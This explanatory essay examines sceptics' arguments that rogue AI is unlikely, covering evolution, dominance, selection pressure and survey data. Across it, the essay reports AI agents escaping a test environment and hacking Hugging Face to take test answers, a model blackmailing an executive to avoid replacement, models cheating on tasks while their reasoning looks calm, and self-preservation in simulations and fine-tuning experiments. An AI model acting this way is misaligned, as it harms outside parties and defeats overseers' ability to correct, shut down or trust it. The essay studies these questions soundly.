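# Why some researchers think killer robots and machines running amok are unlikely

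## What the fear is, and who doubts it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether machines that act on their own could one day do great harm to people. The dispute reached the newspapers in 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race and the entrepreneur Elon Musk tweeted that it might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Several well-known scientists in the field replied that such scenarios were science fiction. The fear has since spread among employees of the companies that build the most capable systems. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of a real risk that AI will soon improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it. Two months later, a researcher at one of those companies said the chance that AI could kill everyone was more than one in ten, according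 to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

Many researchers think killer robots and machines running amok are unlikely. Their reasons range from evolutionary biology to the fact that machines have an off switch, and they do not all have the same disaster in mind.

### Three kinds of disaster

A machine runs amok when it does serious harm that nobody ordered. People use the phrase for quite different events, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

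The oldest version of the fear in fiction is rebellion, in which a machine comes to want something for itself, such as freedom or power, and turns on its makers to get it. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) set the pattern with manufactured workers who rise against their owners and kill every human being but one. The play also introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour.

A machine can also do harm without wishing to, because it pursues a goal that people chose badly. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills four of the five astronauts aboard. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same story, the cause is that HAL has been ordered both to report truthfully to the crew and to hide the mission's purpose from them. In the standard thought experiment, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine given the task of making paperclips uses up its raw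 materials and then starts on everything else within reach, including people. It has no ill will toward them, but it can make paperclips out of their atoms.

A weapon can also malfunction and hit the wrong target because of a sensor error or a programming mistake. TNW's *A beginner's guide to the AI apocalypse* (2020) gives the example of a robot butler that injures its owner because its pressure sensors glitch. TNW considers such accidents a bigger concern than an army of Terminators, which it calls highly unlikely.

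The *Terminator* films (from 1984) combine all of these ideas. Skynet is a weapon, a military computer that starts a nuclear war. In the 1991 sequel it does so because its operators try to switch it off, and audiences remember it as a machine that hates people. The phrase "killer robot" is also ambiguous. In popular use it means a machine that turns on people, while arms control specialists use it for an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. An autonomous weapon that kills exactly the people its commander wants dead is terrible, but it is working as intended rather than running amok.

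A case from July 2026 shows why the distinctions matter. Without being told to, AI models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data, to take the answers to the test. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton describes the replies he received when he wrote about OpenAI's models on social media. One was that software has no intentions, so there was nothing to worry about. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that machines will rebel, but the concern here was what the models did in pursuit of a goal. Newton writes that developers had not programmed the models to attack anyone but had trained them to achieve objectives, and that the models went to great lengths to do so.

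### How a machine comes to have a goal

The difference between programming and training comes up in almost every argument about machines running amok. In older software, a programmer writes each rule the machine follows. Developers of modern AI instead start with a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an automatic procedure sets these weights.

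Training a language model starts with a large amount of text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next. The training program checks which fragment did come next and computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that fragment. (With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* = 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* = 0.01.) The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. After an enormous number of these corrections, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, which requires it to have learned a lot about whatever the text describes.

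Developers then teach the model to be useful. They train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a person, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and it acts only on the score. The assigned goal is what people intend a machine to achieve, and the learned goal is what its behaviour actually tends towards after training. The two are usually similar, because otherwise the products would not sell, but the training method does not guarantee that they match, and engineers cannot identify the learned goal just by reading the weights.

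Even after all this, a model still only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, by running it in a loop. An ordinary program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a command line. The model writes an action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next action, and the loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or somebody stops it. The same loop can control a bank account or a robot's motors, so a flaw that would once have produced only bad text can now lead to a harmful action.

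### What the sceptics deny, and what they accept

Sceptics think machines running amok is unlikely, though hardly any of them think AI is harmless. Their arguments address whether a machine would want to do harm, whether people would build and release one that did, and whether it could succeed. All three answers must be yes for a machine's own goals to cause a catastrophe, so sceptics need to firmly establish only one no. Showing that a machine wouldn't want to do harm does not rule out malfunction, since a machine can break down without wanting anything.

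Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, is the main source of the argument that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. In 2015 he wrote that people who expect machines to have this desire are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto them, a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. He grants that somebody could build a malevolent computer on purpose, and advises against it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador trace the desire to dominate to evolution, which machines never went through. They accept that people may turn AI into weapons and that it will disrupt the job market. Maarten Boudry, a Belgian philosopher of science, denies that competition between AI companies must produce selfish machines, though he thinks machines that reproduced without human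 supervision could be a grave danger. Other sceptics say that a machine has only the goals people give it, or that a truly clever one would understand what people meant by their instructions.

Some researchers expect institutions to be sensible about what they build and release. They argue that nobody would give a powerful machine a careless goal, that engineers test what they make, and that armies want weapons that obey. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most general version of this argument. They call AI a "normal technology", comparable to electricity, and deny that it is a new kind of being that will slip out of human control. The dangers they consider real include accidents, misuse and growing inequality.

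The rest mostly doubt that the machine could succeed. Andrew Ng, while running AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the fear of evil machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He worries about unemployment instead. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, thinks people expect machines to match human abilities far sooner than they will, but he also advises them to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot because it might fall on them. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks AI systems understand less than they seem to, and she is concerned about bias, disinformation and misplaced trust. In the 2023 *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, she and LeCun opposed the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" against the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some sceptics think the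 machine's ability hardly matters, because people could always switch it off.

Some sceptics still worry about the harm AI can do. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, flatly denies that OpenAI or Anthropic can create a machine far more capable than people. But he also calls the experiments behind the Hugging Face break-in reckless, expects more "cyber mayhem" if the companies carry on as they are, and wants outside intervention to stop them. Twelve years earlier, the computer scientist Lanier (2014) made a related complaint in *The Myth Of AI*, where he expected "mass incompetence" rather than Skynet. He thought the talk of machines as creatures was itself the hazard, because it leads people to defer to mediocre algorithms and hides the unpaid human work those algorithms depend on.

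So a sceptic and a worried researcher can agree about what happened last summer, and even about what to do next, but still disagree about whether anything much worse is coming.

### Unlikely is not the same as negligible

In 2014 Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol, listed what would all have to happen for the danger to become real, in a passage reprinted in the 2017 Scientific American column. People would have to build an AI equal to a human being. That AI would have to come to fully understand how it works, and then improve itself until it was superintelligent. It would then have to start consuming resources, by accident or from malice, and people would have to fail to switch it off. Winfield concluded that the risk, "while not impossible, is improbable".

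Suppose, as an illustration, that each of the five steps has a one in four chance of happening, given that the steps before it have happened. The probability of all five is then (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Most people would rightly call a 1 in 1,000 chance improbable, but if the outcome is the death of everyone alive, a little over 8 billion people, the expected loss is about 8 million lives. People don't treat odds of that size as negligible in other settings. About 100,000 commercial flights take off each day, and if one in 1,000 crashed, there would be about 100 crashes a day. It also matters whether the figure covers all of time or a single year. A risk of 1 in 1,000 every year adds up to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, over a century.

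Another weakness of Winfield's chain as reassurance is that it describes only one route to serious harm, and each additional route adds to the total risk. Developers might build a superhuman system themselves, in which case the machine would not need to understand its own workings. A machine could also do serious harm without being superhuman.

Sceptics have good grounds to object that the probabilities in this arithmetic are too unreliable to guide policy, as Narayanan and Kapoor have argued, because there are no past machine takeovers to count and no accepted theory from which to derive a probability. Multiplying an invented probability by a large enough disaster can justify almost anything. If that is right, though, it counts against a confident estimate of 1 in a billion as much as against one of 1 in 1,000. To show that the danger is negligible, a sceptic needs an argument that one of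 the steps is almost impossible on every route, which is much harder than showing that the story is far-fetched.

### What researchers say when asked

Opinion surveys cannot settle any of this, but they show whether the sceptics' views are typical of their field. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Some of them might have been worried about jobs or misuse, however, rather than machines running amok.

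*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) gives more direct evidence, because researchers could answer in their own words. In June and July 2024 the team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts the 7,595 surveys that people started; the analysis used 4,260 responses, about 4.3% of those invited. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of researchers named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, and another 4% named alignment and control, meaning keeping AI in line with what people want. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). One respondent, who mentioned HAL and Skynet, was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but about what people would do with much stupider systems.

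This partly supports the sceptics. But respondents could name only one top worry, so their answers show what they prioritise, not how likely they think each risk is. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of human extinction, and who sees fake news every morning, might well answer "misinformation".

An older survey, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), did ask about odds. It questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, which was 15% of the roughly 20,000 people contacted in 2023, according to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey. One version of the question asked how likely it was that future progress in AI would bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5%, so the typical respondent thought such an outcome unlikely but not negligible.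 The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. The journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Yet 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

There are reasons to doubt those figures. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took the doomsayers' perspective for granted. O’Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as forecasters at all. The answers are also inconsistent. A second group got a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically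 by human inability to control AI, and their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. The narrower outcome cannot be more probable than the broader one, so at least some of these numbers are loose impressions.

The estimates may even be wrong by a huge factor. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given as percentages. AI Impacts answers that the effect has appeared only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally have typed 0% or 1% than 5%. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which way of asking gets closer to what people believe.

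There is less evidence for the obvious suspicion that frightened people were keener to reply. AI Impacts did not mention risk in its invitation, and respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very capable machines had the same median, 5%, as everyone else. Self-selection can distort such a result, though. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a close variant of the question, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band. Knowledge of the subject may also raise estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. That could be because sceptics have not done the reading, or because people who already worry are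 more likely to take up the subject.

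## The argument that machines never evolved a wish to dominate

LeCun and Zador made the best-known case against a machine rebellion in September 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Their central claim is that people expect clever machines to seize power because clever primates do, and machines aren't primates. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It is a means, and it does not supply the goal.
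2. Animals got their basic goals, survival and reproduction, from natural selection. Among our primate ancestors intelligence helped an individual to dominate others, and dominance helped it to reproduce, so in people the two go together.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. Therefore AI systems have no survival instinct and no urge to dominate, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

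Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. LeCun and Zador write that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Bostrom, who thought up the paperclip machine, holds a very similar view, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The premise implies that a clever machine need not want power, but also that it need not be kind. The third premise is more contested because competition between developers may be a form of natural selection, a possibility that *The Selfish Machine* examines.

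Pinker had published a similar argument the year before. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he says the fear confuses intelligence with motivation: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is competitive. He thinks this is a fact about one species of primate, and that a machine people designed could just as easily think like the shmoos, creatures in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner* who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

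The shmoos are a good answer to the idea that intelligence must lead to conquest, but they only show what is possible. "Just as easily" is a claim about likelihood, and supporting it would take evidence about how machines actually come to have their goals. Pinker contrasts machines that people design with animals that evolved. Today's language models fit neither description well, since developers train them rather than designing their motives piece by piece.

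### Dominance in animals

LeCun and Zador suggest that if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, we might not associate intelligence with dominance. They write that female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Female orangutans, they say, do not seek dominance, although males sometimes fight for access to them. They conclude that the desire to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

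They are right about the elephants. *Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants in a productive habitat* (de Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer, 2017) reports only weak dominance relations among females in Sri Lanka. But female African savanna elephants, which are also highly intelligent, do have a hierarchy, based largely on age. The difference may depend on how much elephants can gain by fighting over food. The claim that female orangutans never compete is too strong. *The dark side of the red ape* (Marzec and colleagues, 2016) describes a female in Borneo who attacked another female with a male's help, and the victim died of her wounds, though this is a single case.

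Testosterone explains less than the essay suggests. Female spotted hyenas generally outrank the males that join their clan, even though those males tend to have more testosterone. *Social support drives female dominance in the spotted hyaena* (Vullioud et al., 2019) reports that the animal with more support from the rest of the clan usually won an encounter, whatever its sex. Females tend to have more support because males usually leave the clan they were born in. Similarly, *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck et al., 2025) reports that female bonobos won 61% of their conflicts with males, often by forming coalitions, even though females are smaller. Hormones still matter, since Dloniak, French and Holekamp (2006) found that hyena cubs were more aggressive when their mothers had higher levels of male-type hormones late in pregnancy.

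*Is testosterone linked to human aggression?* (Geniole et al., 2020) pooled many earlier studies and found a correlation of only about 0.05 between a person's usual testosterone level and aggression. Aggression is not the same as seeking dominance, but the essay's argument would lead one to expect a stronger link. On power and intelligence, *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó et al., 2017) found that Swedish politicians scored above the population average on tests of cognitive ability. Powerful people may still rarely be among the very smartest, since so few people are.

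The animal evidence supports LeCun and Zador's main point, that intelligence and dominance do not always go together. It gives less support to their account of the cause. If dominance depends partly on allies and on what there is to gain, a machine's lack of testosterone is little reason to think it would not seek to dominate. All these animals also evolved, so we cannot learn from comparing them what to expect of a mind that did not.

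### From no inherited drive to no drive at all

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without a fourth premise, which LeCun and Zador leave unstated, that only natural selection could give a machine such a drive. They list the ability to fly, along with horns and claws, as a product of evolution, but aircraft fly without having evolved. Pinker jokes that jet planes have surpassed eagles, yet nobody worries that they will swoop down and seize our cattle. He is right, because no one gave jets an appetite, but people did give them the ability to fly. Whether machines could acquire something like an appetite depends on how people make them.

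Machines could acquire a wish to dominate in several ways. Somebody might build it in on purpose, as Pinker accepts. Training might also reward it by accident. Palisade, a group that tests whether AI models resist shutdown, has suggested that self-preserving behaviour could come partly from reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding tasks, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026). Or a machine might work out that staying switched on and gaining resources would help with almost any task. The claim that these things help with almost any task is known as instrumental convergence, and critics put it to LeCun online soon after the essay appeared.

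Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* replies that this last idea relies too much on an analogy with living things. Properly designed AI systems have goals that are conditional and under outside control, so they need not develop ambitions of their own. That may well be true, but it makes a machine's safety depend on its design, whereas LeCun and Zador meant their argument to cover any machine that had not evolved.

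### Motives copied from human text

Language models raise a more specific problem for the argument because, although they never evolved, they learn from text written by people, who did. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) explains why this could matter. Representing the state of mind of a person in a document helps a model predict what that person will say or do next, since a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. Developers later train the model to play a particular character, the helpful assistant. They can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people.

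*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) gives some support to this. The researchers put models in a simulated world where they needed energy to survive, but did not tell them to survive. All of the models behaved in ways recognisably aimed at survival. Some put their own preservation first, while others gave up resources for the group or concentrated on reproducing. The researchers suggest that the models learned these habits from human writing. That is plausible, but the simulation cannot establish where the habits came from, because every model in it had been trained on human writing.

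To find the cause, an experimenter has to change the training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four language models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained from scratch on roughly 550 billion word fragments. The first model learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from the same text after a filter removed most material about AI, including fiction about evil machines. The other two learned from the ordinary text with about 1% artificial documents added, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

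The team then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action, meaning the one contrary to what people would want, offered the machine some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles. For the questions drawn from textbooks, the team had written no matching documents. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

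| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI affects the choices a model makes. The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and that effect lasted. After all four models had received the same further training to be helpful and safe, and when they were instructed to behave well, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra stories about bad AI also behaved better than the ordinary one, and nobody has properly explained why.

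These figures do not show that models want power. A model choosing at random between the two options would pick the misaligned one half the time, and 45% and 51% are both close to that. The models were also small by current standards and only answered questions. The experiment did not test the influence of human writing in general. If anything, its results are somewhat reassuring about that influence, because the filtered model still read about human ambition and rivalry, yet chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues caution, however, that the filtered model probably did not know the considerations behind such harmful actions.

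Anthropic's research on its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, concerns something closer to human motives. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". They recorded the model's internal activity on these stories, averaged it for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all emotions and removed some patterns unrelated to emotion. This left a characteristic pattern for each emotion. They could then strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model worked to check whether it influenced behaviour or merely accompanied it.

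Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early, unreleased version resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. The released version rarely blackmails anyone. Anthropic says that the model inherited these patterns from pretraining, when it learned to predict text, and that later training shaped when they become active.

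This is good evidence that something learned largely from human writing can push a model towards harmful behaviour, but weaker evidence of a drive, which would have to last and operate across many situations. The patterns mostly follow whatever emotion matters in the current passage. When Claude writes a story, they track the feelings of the character in it, and afterwards may go back to tracking those of the assistant. So the model seems to have picked up a stock of human reactions that particular situations set off. Unfortunately, one of the situations in these tests was the prospect of being replaced, and software is replaced all the time.

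Developers could also make such a reaction more general by accident. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on example answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Some of the answers contained arguments that shutting the model down would waste accumulated context and unfinished work. The training carried over when the researchers tested the models in 36 new scenarios, with a second model conducting each conversation and a third scoring it from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. In one conversation, which scored 8, the model openly argued for its own continuation but did not deceive anyone or refuse to cooperate. The researchers wrote the examples for this purpose, so the result shows that text can instil the tendency, but not how often ordinary training does.

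### The reply that it is only imitation

Sceptics accept many of these observations but deny that there is a motive behind them. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, while prompts that constrained the answer suppressed it in most of them. The paper attributes this to the statistical weight of human writing about survival, which often includes pleading and fear. The worried researchers propose the same origin, but the two sides disagree about whether an imitation of human motives should count as a motive.

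Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes the sceptical case by examining the instructions researchers gave the models. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, told a London audience that a chatbot had copied itself to another server when it learned of its replacement, and said it really didn't want to be shut down. But transcripts of such an experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, show that the researchers had instructed the model to achieve its goal at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered. Hinton answered that he had relied on a different source, a report on Anthropic's Claude 4, and that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will realise it has to survive.

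Mitchell told Quanta that this is an old argument and a poor description of how intelligence works. If you ask someone for a cup of coffee, they don't start accumulating all the world's resources to make sure they get it. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thinks a machine could care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, with parts that depend on one another and on the outside world. Such a body would fall apart if it failed to maintain itself, whereas a chatbot's existence doesn't depend on the words it produces.

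Hinton's example is poor evidence of a spontaneous wish to live, because people had told the model to protect its goal at any cost. But such instructions don't explain the simulation, in which nobody set survival as a goal. Di Paolo may be right about what caring requires, but a machine can act as a frightened person would without caring about anything. Mitchell concedes that if such systems have access to your bank account, then "even if they're just role-playing, it could still have catastrophic effects".

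Such an act may also be hard to notice. When Anthropic strengthened the "desperate" pattern during programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly, the model cheated more often. In some cases, its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical while it cheated.

Imitation gives sceptics one reason for optimism. If a model's motives come from its training text, they are easier to change than an evolved instinct. Developers can change the text, as Tice and colleagues did with their stories of well-behaved AI.

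### LeCun's view in 2025 and 2026

A narrower version of the 2019 argument still holds. Intelligence alone gives a machine no reason to dominate anyone, so not every intelligent machine should be expected to rebel. The experiments above are mainly about self-preservation and cheating, and none of them shows a wish to rule people for its own sake. LeCun and Zador tend to treat survival and dominance as the same drive, but an oyster has evolved to survive and shows no drive to dominate. The argument's unstated premise, that a machine without an evolutionary past can have no such drives, does not hold.

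LeCun would still build drives into machines. In posts that Futurism reported, he wrote that evolution had hardwired drives for dominance or submission into people, and that AI assistants would have hardwired drives too. He returned to the idea in August 2025, when Hinton called for machines with nurturing instincts, like a mother's towards her child. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own proposal, "objective-driven AI", in which a machine can act only to complete the objectives that people give it, within fixed guardrails.

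The main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, along with many simpler rules such as not running people over. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* reports that LeCun called them "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals and humans". This position is more demanding than the one in the 2019 essay, which held that machines were safe because they lacked a dangerous drive. Here, engineers have to install the right drives and make sure they keep working. If they can, machines of that design might be safe, but this would not show that the language models companies sell today are safe.

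LeCun still expects people to stay in charge. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares future AI systems to a staff of diligent research assistants. They may be better than people at solving individual problems, but "we will still be their boss", because people use these tools for their own ends and will keep telling them what to work on.

By October 2026 he was also relying on arguments unrelated to evolution. In Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to the Korean reporter 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He argued that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity and that progress is too gradual for a superhuman machine to appear suddenly.

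LeCun had already told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the year's incidents with AI agents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, did not worry him. The agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", he said, and he blamed badly designed test environments. He is right that the break-in can be explained without an urge to dominate. But nobody had asked the agents to attack another company, and an agent can evidently do that without any of the drives that he and Zador say machines lack.

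## The argument that no selection pressure acts on machines

LeCun and Zador assumed that AI systems never went through natural selection. That is true of the past, but something like natural selection could still act on machines now or in the future. People were arguing about this long before computers existed. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". The modern version of the argument is more careful than early predictions of this kind, which tended to treat evolution as progress towards higher forms, an idea biologists have since dropped.

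### Hendrycks's case for selfish machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research group Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between armies will favour selfish machines, even if nobody sets out to build one. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. The members of a population must differ, they must pass on some of their features to the next generation, and some features must lead to more offspring than others. Any population that meets all three conditions evolves by natural selection. The conditions don't require genes, or even life, and AI systems arguably meet them already, since developers build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and keep only the designs that sell.

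Hendrycks then argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Animals help one another mostly when they are related or can expect favours in return. He doubts that either mechanism would protect people from machines that had overtaken them, because people are not related to machines and would have little to offer one that was better than them at everything.

He illustrates how this could happen with a story he calls hypothetical and speculative. Companies give AI agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with constraints such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company changes the constraint to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent has every option a law-abiding agent has, plus a few more, so it does slightly better over time. Rivals copy the company or lose business. Meanwhile, people check the agents' work less and less because they have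 found no problems for months. Agents that gain influence and avoid shutdown also do better, since an agent that isn't running achieves nothing.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a broader sense than the everyday one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at people's expense. By that definition, an AI that helps researchers build a smarter but less understandable successor has behaved selfishly, whatever its goal.

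### Domestication

Boudry and Simon Friederich, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but note that cocker spaniels meet them too. The conditions are only a minimum, and populations that meet them can evolve in very different ways.

They sort these cases using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats every evolving population as a point in an abstract "Darwinian space". Each dimension measures one feature of how the population evolves, such as how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck, and whether small changes in design bring small changes in success. Finches on an island are close to the textbook case of natural selection. Most computer viruses are far from it because they copy themselves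 without mutating. Empires are also far from it because they grow and shrink without having offspring in any clear sense.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems evolve very differently from finches. Developers take ideas from rival companies, whereas finches can't acquire traits from other species. Developers also redesign systems from scratch instead of changing them in small steps. Most importantly, intelligent people decide which variants to make and which to keep. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, using the criterion biologists most often apply to animals, which is who controls reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated, since GPT-5 exists because OpenAI's staff decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild.

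Domestication can reverse the usual effect of selection. For generations people killed dogs that attacked them, or kept those dogs from breeding, which produced many meek and obedient breeds. Other breeders deliberately bred fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich stress that a domesticated machine need not be safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible.

Their main charge against Hendrycks is that he switches between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's conditions, which cover selective breeding as well as selection in the wild, to show that selection acts on AI. But his argument that selection will make AI selfish relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Hendrycks considered this distinction and set it aside in an appendix because it has little theoretical importance in biology. The charge seems fair, because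 the distinction matters a great deal when predicting whether AI will be selfish.

The answer is incomplete, though, because the two sides also define "selfish" differently. Boudry and Friederich would call an AI selfish if its own continued existence were among its unconditional goals, regardless of what its designers wanted. Breeders have little reason to want such an AI. But customers may well want a system that gets results and is also hard to understand or hard to do without, which is selfish only in Hendrycks's broader sense. Domestication would not protect against these traits if breeders like them.

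Competition may also make AI developers careless, so Boudry and Friederich look at how it has affected other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious failures in Pan Am's security, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become safer too, although its early critics expected competition to erode its standards. However, competition improves safety only when somebody who can punish the company notices the harm. An airline's customers are on board when a plane crashes, but an AI agent's victims may not be the company's customers, and if the agent breaks the law without getting caught, the company may never find out.

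Boudry and Friederich admit that engineers understand aircraft and reactors far better than they understand neural networks, but reply that breeders also worked for thousands of years without knowing about genes. They mention that such breeding had risks, including potato varieties that turned poisonous. This example weakens their reassurance. Growers can at least test a new potato for poison, whereas an AI system might behave differently during a test.

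### How quickly a selfish variant would spread

How much control breeders need depends partly on how fast a selfish variant can spread. Suppose 1 in 10,000 copies of an AI agent is a selfish variant, and in each round of copying this variant leaves 10% more copies than an ordinary one. The ratio of selfish to ordinary copies starts at 1 to 9,999 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, so after *n* rounds it is 1.1ⁿ/9,999. Selfish copies outnumber ordinary ones after 97 rounds. For the first 48 rounds they make up less than 1% of the population, so a casual inspection would probably miss them.

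If people find and delete a fraction *d* of the selfish copies in each round, the growth factor becomes 1.1 × (1 − *d*), which is below 1 if *d* is more than 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9.1%. If they delete 10% of the selfish copies each round, the variant dwindles, halving about every 69 rounds. If they delete only 5%, it still becomes the majority, but only after about 210 rounds.

This supports Boudry and Friederich's argument more than one might expect, because breeders don't have to be very good at removing a slightly advantageous trait to keep it rare. But the share they have to remove rises with the advantage. A variant that leaves twice as many copies as its rivals dwindles only if people remove more than half of its copies each round. The share also rises if people delete ordinary copies by mistake. If they delete 5% of those, they have to catch about 13.6% of the copies of a selfish variant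 with a 10% advantage.

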